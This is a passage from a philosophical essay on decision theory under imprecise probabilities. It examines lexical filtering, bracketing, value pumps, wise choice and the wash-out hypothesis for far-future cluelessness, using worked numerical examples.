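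Lappalainen could instead adopt Levi's stricter first step, but Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, points out that an option can be best on one distribution and terrible on others. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible normative views, and in a lexical order it would override every lower rank. For instance, a person would have to break a promise if, on every distribution, some other option were better for welfare, even by a tiny margin.

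The second steps also differ. Both barriers are E-admissible for the council, since each is best for welfare on one distribution. If the worst case is the lowest expected welfare, it is 5 for A and 7 for B, so maximin selects B, whereas filtering selects A. Levi's method has the advantage of deciding only by the value that the council considers most important. But it also makes the council cautious in a way that its beliefs and values may not support, whereas filtering uses beauty, which the council already cares about. If the council does care about avoiding bad worst cases, it could make caution a separate rank above beauty.

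In *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, Herlitz (2019) shows that methods of this general kind can lead to inconsistent choices from different menus of options. He suggests that their defenders should restrict which criteria they allow in the second step.

### Choosing without a second criterion

Some philosophers think that a person can choose reasonably under indeterminacy without consulting another value. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers Alpha, who is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a last party. Alpha cares only about his own good.

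| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 percent chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But indeterminate survival is not a chance of survival, and Williams finds no comparable rule for combining the columns. He develops a model on which it is rational for Alpha to invest on some occasions and reject the same offer on others. On one interpretation of the model, Alpha makes up his mind about whether he is Omega when he is forced to act, although he has no basis for either answer.

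Lexical filtering would make Alpha's behaviour constant if he had even a trivial second value. Suppose he dislikes paperwork, and investing involves some. Investing is better by 90 if Omega is Alpha and worse by 10 if not, so he moves to the second rank and rejects the offer because of the paperwork. Increasing the prize only raises the 90, so he would reject the offer however large the prize was.

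Williams argues that someone who rejects every such offer in effect treats indeterminate survival as non-survival. Filtering can avoid this charge. If Alpha knew that Omega was someone else, he would reject the offer at the first rank, even if his second value favoured investing. If his survival is indeterminate, fondness for the broker at the second rank would be enough to make him invest. Alpha therefore treats the two situations differently, although he still gives up a possible fortune to avoid filling in a form.

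### How often low-ranked values decide

Cases like the barriers may be common when the highest rank covers welfare in the far future. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni suggests that people may be unable to compare most interventions by their effects on that welfare. If so, filtering by welfare will remove few of the options that people seriously consider, and lower-ranked values will decide most of their choices.

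A donor might rank welfare, duty, virtue, self-interest and beauty in that order. She cannot compare two charities by welfare, has made no promise to either, and thinks supporting either would be equally virtuous. If only one qualifies for a tax deduction, she must give to that one, so her finances determine where the money goes even though she ranks welfare lexically above them.

She could avoid this result if she had a separate concern for people alive today and ranked it just below welfare as a whole. In the earlier choice between saving a child from malaria and granting a wish, she would then favor bed nets by 10 to 1. This concern would have to be one of her values. She could not rank the empirical hypothesis that her effects on the future soon fade there instead, a restriction that Jim Buhler finds strange.

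The order of the lower ranks matters a lot in practice. When one charity is determinately better on virtue and another on beauty, two donors who agree completely about welfare will choose differently if they rank virtue and beauty in opposite orders. Most people have thought less carefully about that order than about what matters most, and their intuitions about trade-offs are likely to be weaker there.

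Small changes in the representor can also change which rank determines the choice. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under maximality, a person can go from complete indeterminacy to full preference by drawing the boundary of her representor slightly differently. Under filtering, the same change can reverse the verdict. Suppose a barrier is less beautiful on every distribution, and better for welfare on all but one at the edge, where it is worse by 0.1. If the council includes that distribution, it rejects the barrier on grounds of beauty, but otherwise it chooses the barrier on grounds of welfare.

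Vinding suggests comparing options by degree instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the council's original barriers, A's range of 5 to 10 has a midpoint of 7.5 and a half-width of 2.5, while B is always at 7. The result is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 in favour of A. If that were enough to settle the choice, the council would not need to consider beauty. Clifton doubts such measures would help much, because he thinks the boundaries of people's representors are too fuzzy to yield even a degree of preference.

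### Conflicts within a rank and comparisons without numbers

A rank may contain several values that the person cannot weigh against each other, even though none has lexical priority over the rest. Lappalainen handles this by giving the rank a set of utility functions instead of one. An option is determinately better than another at that rank only if every combination of a utility function and a distribution supports it. Levi combines unsettled values with unsettled beliefs in the same way.

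Suppose a woman is deciding whether to change jobs, and one of her ranks contains both friendship and creativity. Each cell shows the value of the new job minus that of the old one.

| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | +2 | +3 |
| Creativity | −1 | +4 |

The two values conflict on the first distribution, while the new job is better in both respects on the second. Lappalainen treats the whole rank as indeterminate, rather than letting her set aside the first distribution because it doesn't settle the choice and follow the second. This seems right, since the new job may well be worse for her creativity.

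Adding a value to a rank can therefore make the rank less influential. If friendship were alone at this rank, it would settle the choice in favour of the new job. Because creativity shares the rank, the choice depends on whatever she ranks next, which could be the length of the commute.

Filtering doesn't require numbers. Someone who cannot calculate expected values can still use it if she can tell, at each rank, whether one option is determinately better than another. SLD requires more, because she must also distinguish an exact tie from incomparability. With filtering, if she finds neither of two letters kinder than the other, she can move on without asking whether they are exactly equally kind. Levi's first step is also harder to use, because she must know which option is best on each distribution.

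But people with limited time may fail to find a determinate comparison where one exists. Lappalainen suggests that they move down a rank when they cannot find one, and allows them to stop before consulting every lower value. This makes the procedure usable, but a lower value may then decide a choice only because the person gave up too soon on a higher one.

She can guard against this by treating further research as one of her options, but under filtering, research has to survive the lower ranks too. Suppose the council could study rainfall for several years before it builds anything, and cannot tell whether the delay would be better or worse for welfare. The study then survives the first rank along with A. But if years without a barrier would be determinately less beautiful than years with A, the council must reject the study, even though it might have shown which barrier was better for welfare.

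## Checking the filter for inconsistent choices

Filtering selects at least one option from any finite menu, but its selections may be inconsistent across different choices. Lappalainen describes three ways this can happen. A person's choices between pairs of options can be circular, her choice can change when she loses an option she would not have taken, and she can be willing to pay not to learn something relevant.

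### Choices that go in a circle

Suppose a council is considering three reservoir designs and ranks welfare lexically above beauty. It has two probability distributions, which differ on welfare but not on beauty.

| | Welfare, first distribution | Welfare, second distribution | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, the welfare comparison is indeterminate, so the council decides by beauty and chooses A. The welfare comparison between B and C is also indeterminate, so the council again decides by beauty and chooses B. But C is better than A for welfare on both distributions, so the council chooses C over A without considering beauty, and its three choices form a cycle.

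The cycle arises because the rank that settles a comparison varies between pairs, with beauty settling two of these comparisons and welfare the third. This is possible because indeterminacy is not transitive. On welfare, A is incomparable with B, and B with C, yet C is better than A. C has one more unit of welfare than A on each distribution, which is too small an improvement to make C comparable with B.

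The cycle requires both lexical ranks and vague beliefs. With a single distribution, the council could order all its options by comparing their vectors. With several distributions but only one rank, it would prefer one option to another only if the first were at least as good on every distribution and better on some, and such preferences cannot form a cycle.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is transitive by definition, so a ranking with cycles cannot be about which options are better. Kollin and colleagues defend bracketing against this objection by saying that a ranking can guide choice without showing which options are better. Lappalainen could say the same about filtering. The council can also still choose when all three designs are available, despite the cycle. It rules out A because C is better for welfare, then builds B because B is better than C on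 beauty.

### An option that matters without being chosen

The council builds B when all three designs are available, but it must build A if C is withdrawn. This violates Sen's alpha, named after the economist Amartya Sen. Under this principle, an option permissible in a larger menu is also permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. Lappalainen gives a separate example of a violation.

| | Welfare, first distribution | Welfare, second distribution | Beauty |
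|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

C is better than B for welfare on both distributions, so B is eliminated at the first rank. A and C are incomparable for welfare, and A is more beautiful, so the council chooses A. If C is not available, no remaining option is determinately better than B for welfare, so B reaches the second rank and beats A by 5 to 0.

Lappalainen doesn't think this is much of a problem. Sen's alpha is appealing because options that don't matter should not affect a choice, but C does matter here, since it is the reason welfare rules out B. This explains well why the council may not build B while C is available, but less well why it should then build A, which is less beautiful than B and not determinately better for welfare. A contractor who wanted to build A could get the council to choose it over B by adding C to the menu, knowing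 that the council would never build C.

Such a violation also makes the choice depend on which options the council has thought of. If it has overlooked C, it must build B, which a better-informed council would have to reject. The more permissive rule SLD, under which the council considers beauty only when options tie exactly on welfare, avoids this. It permits A and C from the full menu and A and B from the smaller one, so A is permissible in both. Still, a single violation of Sen's alpha doesn't guarantee a loss of welfare, because A, chosen from the full menu, and B, chosen from the smaller one, are incomparable for welfare.

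### Paying not to learn

New information can also change which rank settles a comparison. According to the sure-thing principle, if a person would choose an option whether she learned that a claim was true or that it was false, she should choose it without knowing which. DiGiovanni found that filtering and some forms of bracketing can violate this principle.

The following story fits the numbers Lappalainen gives for such a case. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and a sealed envelope contains the word "heads" or "tails". The council has no evidence about which, so one of its distributions gives "heads" probability 1 and the other gives "tails" probability 1. Compared with B, option A increases welfare by 10 units if the coin matches the envelope and reduces it by 2 if it doesn't. B is more beautiful by 1 in either case.

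| A minus B | Before seeing the coin | After seeing heads | After seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, first distribution | +4 | +10 | −2 |
| Welfare, second distribution | +4 | −2 | +10 |
| Beauty | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Before the council sees the coin, the probability of a match is one half on both distributions. A is therefore better for welfare by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, and the council chooses A. If it sees heads, a match is certain on the first distribution and impossible on the second. A and B are then incomparable for welfare, and the council chooses B because B is better for beauty. If it sees tails, the distributions swap places and the council again chooses B. The council therefore chooses A before seeing the coin, even though it would choose B after seeing either result.

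When learning something makes a person's beliefs vaguer, as it does here, philosophers call the change dilation. It is a known feature of imprecise probabilities, and it can make information harmful. If the council looks at the coin, it will choose B, which by its present beliefs is worse for welfare by 4 on both distributions. It would therefore give up any amount of welfare below 4 to avoid looking, even though looking does not itself reduce welfare.

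Incomparable values can have the same effect without any vagueness in the probabilities. In the philosopher Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening puzzle, a fair coin decides which of two prizes goes in the left-hand box and which in the right-hand box, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. Suppose the prizes are paintings that a collector cannot rank, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. Before she opens the boxes, the right-hand one is better, because it offers the same chance of each painting plus a dollar. Once she has opened them, the contents are incomparable. If the left-hand box is better on a lower-ranked value, such as beauty, filtering requires her to choose the right-hand box before opening them and the left-hand box afterwards, whichever painting each contains.

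SLD does not require such a reversal. In the coin and envelope case, it requires A beforehand and permits either option afterwards. It does conflict with a weaker principle, that two options should already be incomparable if they would be incomparable whatever a person learned. DiGiovanni finds this principle less plausible than the sure-thing principle, and the coin case supports him because A is better for welfare on every distribution before the council looks.

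### From a cycle to a sure loss

Cycles can also make the council lose welfare. Suppose it has chosen design A for the reservoir, and a developer offers it a series of swaps, each of which reduces welfare by 0.5 units. It accepts C in place of A, because C is better for welfare by 1 before the reduction. It then accepts B in place of C, because the two are incomparable for welfare even after the reduction and B is more beautiful. For the same reason, it accepts A in place of B. The council now has A again and has lost 1.5 units of welfare on both distributions. The same swaps would leave it worse off with any reduction below 1 unit per swap.

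The council can avoid this particular loss by looking ahead. If it knows it would accept the last swap, it can see that accepting the second would lead back to A at a total cost of 1.5, so it will stop at C. But Kollin and colleagues discuss another sequence, the upfront value-pump, that leads people to a loss because they look ahead. The council starts with A and gets the following offers, all without a fee.

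1. It can swap A for A−, which is just like A except that it has 0.1 less welfare on both distributions. If it accepts, the offers end.
2. If it refused A−, it can swap A for B, and again the offers end if it accepts.
3. If it refused both, it can swap A for C or keep A.

Reasoning backwards, the council sees that it would choose C over A at the third stage. Its choice at the second stage is therefore in effect between B and C, and it would choose B. This makes the first stage a choice between A− and B. The two are incomparable in welfare, since A− is worse by 2.1 on the first distribution and better by 0.9 on the second. The council accepts A− because it is more beautiful.

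The council has given up 0.1 units of welfare for nothing, since it could have kept A by refusing every offer. It could also have had C, which is better than A− for welfare by 1.1 on both distributions. This is especially awkward for filtering, because acting on lexically lower values was supposed to involve no loss of higher ones, yet the council's concern for beauty has led to a determinate loss of welfare.

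### Choosing whole plans

Lappalainen's solution is for the council to choose among whole plans, using a method called wise choice. *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) contrasts wise choice with two standard methods. Sophisticated choice is the backward reasoning that led the council to accept A−. It assumes separability, the principle that what a person should do later does not depend on what she did or could have done earlier. Resolute choice rejects separability and treats a sequence of decisions as a single choice of plan at the start.

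Wise choice, which Rabinowicz favours, also rejects separability, but it treats the order of the decisions as relevant. A wise person still reasons backwards, and follows a plan only if she would never have reason to abandon it. Rabinowicz focuses mainly on people who violate the independence axiom. Kollin and colleagues apply wise choice to incomparable options, and Lappalainen adapts it to lexical ranks.

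In Lappalainen's version, the council first rejects any plan that would pass through a stage at which another feasible plan leads to determinately more welfare. It then uses beauty to choose among the plans that remain. The upfront value-pump has four plans, ending in A−, B, C or A. The council rules out keeping A, because C is better for welfare at the third stage, and rules out accepting A−, because C is better for welfare than that too. B and C are incomparable for welfare, and B is more beautiful, so the council refuses A− and accepts B. Filtering also selects B from A, B and C together.

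The drawback is that the council must sometimes act against filtering's verdict on a pair of options. It refuses A− and ends up with B, although it would choose A− if those were the only two options. Kollin and colleagues admit that their version of bracketing has the same feature. They reply that a determinate comparison of total consequences should take precedence over a bracketing verdict that ignores some of them. Lappalainen can give a similarly good reply. By sticking to its plan, the council puts welfare ahead of beauty, as its lexical order requires.

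The importance of the council's history is harder to accept. In the series of swaps with fees, wise choice leads the council to stop at B and refuse the last swap. Another council with the same values might have started with B and received only that last offer. It should accept, because A is more beautiful and the welfare comparison is indeterminate. The two councils have the same design and the same offer, but the first should refuse because of opportunities it had earlier. Rabinowicz considers redescribing such problems so that a person's history becomes part of her options. This would make wise choice a form of sophisticated choice, but he finds that it has drawbacks and limits.

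Planning is less successful in the case of the coin and envelope. The council can now plan to look at the coin and choose A whatever it sees. This is better for welfare than either paying not to look or looking and always choosing B, so the council rejects both of those plans. But it could also plan to choose A only if it sees heads. Compared with always choosing B, this plan is better for welfare by 5 on the first distribution and worse by 1 on the second, while always choosing A is better by 4 on both, so the two plans are incomparable in welfare. Choosing A only on heads gives up half a unit of expected beauty, and always choosing A gives up a whole unit. If the council compares plans by their overall results, it will therefore prefer choosing A only on heads, or only on tails, to always choosing A. The council no longer pays not to look, but it lets the coin determine its choice even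 though neither result is a reason to prefer A.

Kollin and colleagues suspect that their own planning rule also has trouble with information, because it may not recommend gathering information when that seems clearly required. Clifton explains that the rule selects at the start which consequences to consider and never revises the selection, even though new evidence might be a good reason to.

Planning also takes time and foresight. Lappalainen concedes that ordinary people may be unable to form complete plans, and may not recognise a losing series of trades until they are in it. A rule without cycles would protect them even if they foresaw nothing. Wise choice therefore gives much less protection to a real council that gets its offers one at a time than to ideal reasoners.

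### Whether the lexical order is to blame

These problems can also arise without lexical ranks. The inconsistency that Herlitz warns of in two-step methods is a violation of Basic Contraction Consistency, also called Sen's alpha, and it can occur even when the secondary criterion is not a less important value. In Levi's example of the two gambles, his method permits either gamble and rules out declining, because declining is not best on any distribution. If the second gamble is withdrawn, declining is best on some distributions, and Levi's second step selects it because its worst case of 0 is better than the first gamble's −45. The first gamble is then no longer permissible, although the person has only one value throughout.

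Bracketing can also produce cycles, as Kollin and colleagues show with an example involving two people and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2, event | Person 2, no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When a donor compares A with B, the effect on person 2 is indeterminate and would make the total indeterminate, so she sets person 2 aside and chooses A. She chooses B over C for the same reason. But when she compares A with C, C is better for person 2 by 8 or 10, which is more than person 1 loses, so she counts both people and chooses C. The people she counts vary from pair to pair, just as the deciding rank varies in filtering. Kollin and colleagues mention that one could restrict bracketing to menus where the donor sets aside the same people in every comparison, but they think this may be ad hoc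 and would limit the theory's scope.

Cycles can arise even with precise beliefs, as they did when the council ignored small differences in welfare between bridges. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered people lotteries that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Under certain conditions, their preferences formed cycles consistently and predictably. Regenwetter and Guo explain in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences* that Tversky suggested participants were following lexicographic semiorders, which are rules that also ignore small differences. A participant might choose the larger prize when the chances of winning differ only slightly, but the likelier prize when they differ a lot.

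It is unclear how often people choose this way. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported Tversky's findings on lotteries, but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. In any case, someone who follows a semiorder can escape the cycle by taking small differences into account, but the council cannot, because its beliefs about welfare contain no finer comparison.

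The limits that Herlitz proposes for secondary criteria resemble the conditions that philosophers place on making a vague word precise. A precise definition of "tall", for instance, must not exclude anyone who is clearly tall. On a natural reading, a secondary criterion must likewise never reverse a determinate ranking given by the primary one. Beauty fails this test in the reservoir case, because it ranks A above C although C is determinately better for welfare. A criterion that ranked designs by their lowest expected welfare would pass, and it would remove the cycle by putting C first, A second and B third. But it is only another way of assessing welfare, and filtering was meant to let the council's other values count as well.

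Leaving the indeterminacy unresolved also has risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that choices between incommensurable options can lead people to make a series of decisions that serves their own concerns badly. Elga uses a similar problem to argue against imprecise probabilities. One bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but someone with vague enough beliefs about the event may refuse each bet in turn. Chandler defends imprecise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and argues that Elga's case against them is inadequate.

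In Elga's example, the person isn't required to refuse the bets. But if she also had a lexically lower dislike of gambling, filtering without a plan would require her to refuse both. Similarly, SLD permits the council to make the series of swaps that returns it to A with less welfare, while filtering requires each swap. This is a disadvantage of filtering compared with SLD, but not a reason to prefer bracketing, which can also require a losing series.

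In a later chapter, Herlitz describes a similar trade-off for indeterminacy in general. Some ways of choosing cause problems over a series of decisions, while others violate basic contraction consistency or produce cycles. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle about the boxes and reaches the related conclusion that no decision theory that allows for such incomparable options can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints. Herlitz suggests that if indeterminacy makes otherwise acceptable ways of choosing break basic requirements of rationality, perhaps reasons cannot be indeterminate. Someone who accepted this would need neither filtering nor bracketing, because her most important value would already rank her options.

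## Trying to divide empirical possibilities into units

A person could try to divide her beliefs about the world into units, instead of dividing her normative commitments. When choosing between A and B, she might act only on the hypothesis that her action's effects soon fade.

### The wash-out hypothesis

According to the wash-out hypothesis, an action's effects disappear after about a century. There is some reason to take this seriously, since, as Buhler points out, it may be very hard to affect the many beings who could live in the far future. For example, permanent changes in the course of history may be very unlikely, or nearly unavoidable whatever anyone does now. The hypothesis is less plausible for actions such as releasing carbon, which will stay in the atmosphere for tens of thousands of years.

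Evidence about forecasting is sometimes used to support the hypothesis. A contributor to the online discussion *Far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do* cites David Bernard's estimates of how much to discount long-range forecasts. On the central estimate, a forecast of an action's value 561 years ahead should count for a tenth of its face value, and one 6,168 years ahead for a hundredth. Other estimates of when the weight falls to a tenth range from 68 to about 13,300 years. The contributor takes this to be the time by which 90 percent of the action's effects have occurred, and thinks even these estimates are too long. But the estimates measure how far to trust a forecast, not whether the effects fade. Someone could distrust every forecast about the year 3000 and still believe that her actions will make an enormous difference then.

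Jim Buhler raised the wash-out hypothesis in a comment on Lappalainen's EA Forum post about lexical filtering. He imagines having about 10 percent credence in it. If it is true, he can use utilitarianism to decide what to do, but overall he is clueless about welfare, so under lexical filtering he moves down to his next value, perhaps beauty. Buhler finds this strange because he considers utilitarianism combined with the wash-out hypothesis "infinitely more plausible" than valuing beauty. Both could guide his choice, so he asks why moving down to beauty is more legitimate than acting as if the hypothesis were true.

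Plausibility is not quite the right basis for this comparison, because ranks in lexical filtering are not rival hypotheses with probabilities. A person can be certain that she values beauty and also certain that it matters far less than welfare. But Buhler's question is just as serious if we ask it about importance instead. Someone who cares about welfare above all might well prefer acting on an incomplete picture of welfare to acting on a complete picture of beauty.

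### Three claims that conflict

Lappalainen replies that the following three claims cannot all be true.

1. The difference between the wash-out hypothesis and its rival, that the effects last, is empirical.
2. The two hypotheses are separate units, so a person can move from one to the other and act on it.
3. She has numerical credences in them.

The argument is that numerical credences merge the hypotheses. If someone has 10 percent credence in the wash-out hypothesis, then every distribution in her representor includes a 10 percent chance that her choice makes no difference to anything more than a century away. Each distribution p is a mixture:

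p = 0.1 × p(given that the effects fade) + 0.9 × p(given that they last)

Therefore, when she evaluates her options by utilitarianism, she has already taken the wash-out hypothesis into account. In Lappalainen's view, she cannot then move to a separate utilitarianism for a world where that hypothesis is true, because there isn't one.

For A and B, the gap is +10 if the effects fade and anywhere from −990 to +1010 if they last. With a weight of 0.1 on fading and 0.9 on lasting, the expected gap ranges from 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−990) = −890 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1010 = +910. Giving these weights to the near-term and clueless views produced the same range.

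Lappalainen accepts that the first two claims could be true together. A person without numerical credences in the hypotheses could consider them in lexical order, starting with the one on which the effects last and moving to the other if the first didn't settle the matter. But this would require some structure in the empirical possibilities that puts one hypothesis before the other, and Lappalainen does not know what it would be. Someone who uses an unordered set of distributions seems to deny that she has such a structure.

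The conflict is real for anyone who maximizes expected value, but the mixture equation does not rule out separate hypotheses. We can use it to combine two conditional distributions into one or to divide one distribution into two. Frank Jackson's doctor, who cannot tell the complete cure from the poison, can still work out what would be best if the first drug were the cure and what would be best if it were the poison. She prescribes the partial cure because she follows a further rule of weighting each possibility by its probability and adding up the results.

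All three claims can hold under a different rule, such as the one Lee-Stronach proposes for small risks. A driver who follows it gives a fatal accident a numerical probability, treats the accident as a separate outcome, and ignores it because it is so improbable. The rule would not help with A and B, since it sets aside improbable outcomes and the wash-out hypothesis is the less probable of the two. But it shows that people can have a numerical credence in an empirical possibility without being committed to including it in a sum.

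Lappalainen is therefore right about lexical filtering when the person compares options by expected value at each rank, but not about decision rules in general. Buhler's question calls for a rule that lets a person act on a hypothesis she thinks is probably false. But if she set aside the possibility of lasting effects whenever it didn't settle which option was better, she would choose A whether her credence in the wash-out hypothesis was 10 percent or one in a million. This is a drawback because her credence was her reason for taking the hypothesis seriously.

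### Bracketing over hypotheses

We can construct such a rule by applying top-down bracketing to empirical hypotheses, weighting each by the person's credence in it. The wash-out hypothesis contributes 0.1 × 10 = +1, and its rival contributes between −891 and +909. Only the wash-out hypothesis yields a comparison, so under this rule she should choose A.

This verdict depends on treating "the effects last" as one hypothesis. In the constructed case, the range came from the possibility that A leads to either a lasting gain or a lasting loss of 10,000 points relative to B, with the probability of the gain anywhere from 45 to 55 percent. The person could count the gain and the loss as separate hypotheses. Or suppose she thinks there is exactly a 1 percent chance that A leads to the loss by one route, such as a future war. She could then count that route as one hypothesis and everything else, including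 the wash-out hypothesis, as another.

| Hypotheses | Weighted gaps (A minus B) | Maximal sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects fade; effects last | +1; −891 to +909 | Fade | A |
| Effects fade; lasting gain; lasting loss | +1; about +4,054 to +4,955; about −4,945 to −4,046 | Fade + gain; fade + loss | Either |
| Loss by one route; everything else | −99.9; −790.1 to +1,009.9 | Loss by one route | B |

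The three divisions describe the same beliefs but lead to three different verdicts. One could reject the last division as contrived, because the possibilities in "everything else" have nothing in common except that they are not that war. The second is much harder to reject, because "A does lasting good" and "A does lasting harm" are ordinary empirical hypotheses, and arguably more natural than "A has lasting effects of some kind".

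Whenever a hypothesis gives no verdict because the effects could go either way, a person can divide it, as in the second division, into hypotheses that specify which way they go. Each of these favours one of the options, so neither can be set aside for lack of a verdict. To choose A, she needs a reason to stop dividing while the hypothesis about lasting effects is still vague enough to set aside.

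### Ignoring the vaguest outcomes

Lappalainen instead tried keeping each probability distribution whole and changing what counts as valuable. A person who ranks welfare first adds lower ranks, each a copy of welfare that leaves out some outcomes. A copy leaves out an outcome if her range of credences in it, given one of the options, is wider than that copy's cut-off. The copies with the widest cut-offs come first, so that she ignores no more than she has to. The widths come from her representor, but she has to supply the cut-offs and the list of outcomes herself.

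Lappalainen concludes that this method fails. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3, and an action would bring a certain benefit of 1 but might also cause a harm of 10. The person's credence in the harm ranges from 0 to 0.4, so the action's expected value ranges from −3 to +1, and it is incomparable with doing nothing. But the range of credences is 0.4 wide, which exceeds the cut-off, so the filter removes the harm and the action is worth exactly 1, the most optimistic value in the original range. Jesse Clifton devised a case with the same result, in which ignoring a vague possibility amounts to assuming the best.

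Now suppose the harm would strike one of two equally exposed villages. If the person lists harm to each village as a separate outcome, she has a credence of 0 to 0.2 in each. Both ranges are narrower than the cut-off, so both harms count and the action is again worth between −3 and +1. She therefore no longer has a reason to act, even though the danger is the same.

The method can also remove an outcome that the person has good reason to expect. If her credence in a good of 10 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, its expected value is at least 4 on every distribution, but the filter sets its value to 0. This would not matter if she were only comparing it with a certain good of 1, because the uncertain good is better by between 3 and 7 in the unfiltered comparison, so she would never reach the filter.

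It does matter if the option with the uncertain good also has the far-future effects of the constructed case. The comparison is then indeterminate without a cut-off. It is still indeterminate at a cut-off of 0.3, because she leaves out the uncertain good but keeps the far-future effects, in which her credences range only from 0.45 to 0.55. If she lowers the cut-off to 0.05, she leaves out both and chooses the certain good by 1 to 0. She would have chosen the other option if she had ignored only the far-future effects, which made her clueless.

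Wide ranges of credence are therefore a poor guide to what causes cluelessness. In the constructed case, a narrow range is enough to cause it because the stakes are so high. Lappalainen mentions measuring width by the ratio between the highest and lowest credence, but this would not help here. The highest credence in the far-future gain is about 1.2 times the lowest, while the highest credence in the near-term good is twice the lowest. Any cut-off strict enough to remove the far-future effects would remove the near-term good too.

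The ratio also depends on how a person lists outcomes. She might have a credence of exactly 0.4 that the near-term good will come about by one route, and a credence of 0 to 0.4 that it will come about by another. If her cut-off allowed the highest credence to be up to three times the lowest, she would count all of the good if she listed it as one outcome, but only the part from the first route if she listed the routes separately.

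A more promising version would ignore effects whose direction is unclear. In a discussion of how the research organisation Rethink Priorities should treat the side effects of donations, Buhler tentatively favours assigning 0 to an effect if its value could be positive or negative and any exact figure would be arbitrary. He adds that one can ignore such an effect in a decision and still want more research on it. On this approach, the harm to the villages still counts, because it could not be a benefit, and so does the near-term good. The far-future effects in the constructed case are ignored if the person treats them as one effect. If she treats the lasting gain and the lasting loss as two effects, each has a clear direction, so both count and she is clueless again.

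Lappalainen thinks the underlying idea is that the less arbitrary parts of a person's beliefs should take priority over the more arbitrary ones. On this view, how arbitrary a belief is depends on what it is based on rather than how wide its range of credences is. This seems right, since someone might have a narrow range of credences about the year 3000 only because she has not thought of many possibilities. But Lappalainen has not found a way to make the idea precise enough to use.

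### Equal probabilities

The principle of indifference, an older approach, assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Unlike the filter, it does not put some possibilities ahead of others or leave any out. But it requires a list of possibilities, and as Richard Bradley has noted, the probabilities it assigns depend on how finely the list describes the outcomes.

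Suppose the person lists three possibilities: the effects fade, A leads to a lasting gain, or A leads to a lasting loss. Including A's near-term advantage, the differences in value between A and B are +10, +10,010 and −9,990. If she gives each possibility a probability of one third, A is better by 10 in expectation. If she instead lists two routes to the loss, such as war and environmental damage, there are four possibilities with a probability of one quarter each. The expected difference is then (10 + 10,010 − 9,990 − 9,990) / 4 = −2,490, so B is better. Her credence that the effects fade has also fallen from a third to a quarter, although she has learned nothing about whether they do.

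The principle is more convincing when the evidence is symmetrical, as in Hilary Greaves's example of picking up a pen with either hand. The symmetry explains why the two possibilities belong on the list as a pair. In complex cluelessness, the arguments on each side don't come in matching pairs that the person could count.

### Ranking whole distributions

A person could avoid listing outcomes by ranking the probability distributions in her representor instead. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed such a method in 1982. They suppose that some distributions are more reliable than others, depending on the quantity and quality of the information behind them. The person sets aside every distribution below a chosen level of reliability. She then finds each option's lowest expected value on the remaining distributions and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

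They illustrate the idea with Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a lot about both players in the first match and expects it to be very even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which. Giving each player a single probability of one half would hide these differences in what she knows.

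Suppose each bet wins 3 or loses 2. For the first match, only distributions close to one half are reliable. If we take the probability to be one half, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so Julie should accept. For the second, no distribution is more reliable than any other. If she keeps them all, the expected value could be as low as −2, so she should decline. For the third, she can set aside the distributions near one half but must keep those near 0 and 1, so she should decline again.

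This ordering is closer to what Lappalainen wanted than an ordering by width, because it depends on what a person's beliefs are based on. But it does not separate the wash-out hypothesis from its rival. A person with 10 percent credence in the hypothesis gives it that probability on every distribution she takes seriously. A distribution on which the effects are certain to fade would be less reliable, since her evidence does not support certainty, so raising the required reliability would remove it first. Among the remaining distributions, she would need evidence that those favouring A were more reliable than those favouring B. Someone who is clueless about the far future has too little such evidence, or none.

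Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) uses an ordering based on confidence. A person has a series of sets of probability distributions, each inside the next. The larger the set on which a judgement holds, the more confident she is in it. She requires more confidence when the stakes are higher, so she consults a larger set. For a small bet on the weather she might use her best guess, but when deciding whether to build a nuclear plant she would also consider distributions she thinks less likely to be right.

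Suppose that, if the effects last, the expected far-future difference between A and B is between −5 and +5 on her smallest set, and between −1000 and +1000 on her largest. Including A's near-term advantage of 10 and a 10 percent chance that the effects fade, A's expected advantage on the smallest set ranges from 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, so A is better on every distribution in that set. But the effects at stake are enormous, which is a reason to use the largest set, and A and B are incomparable on that set.

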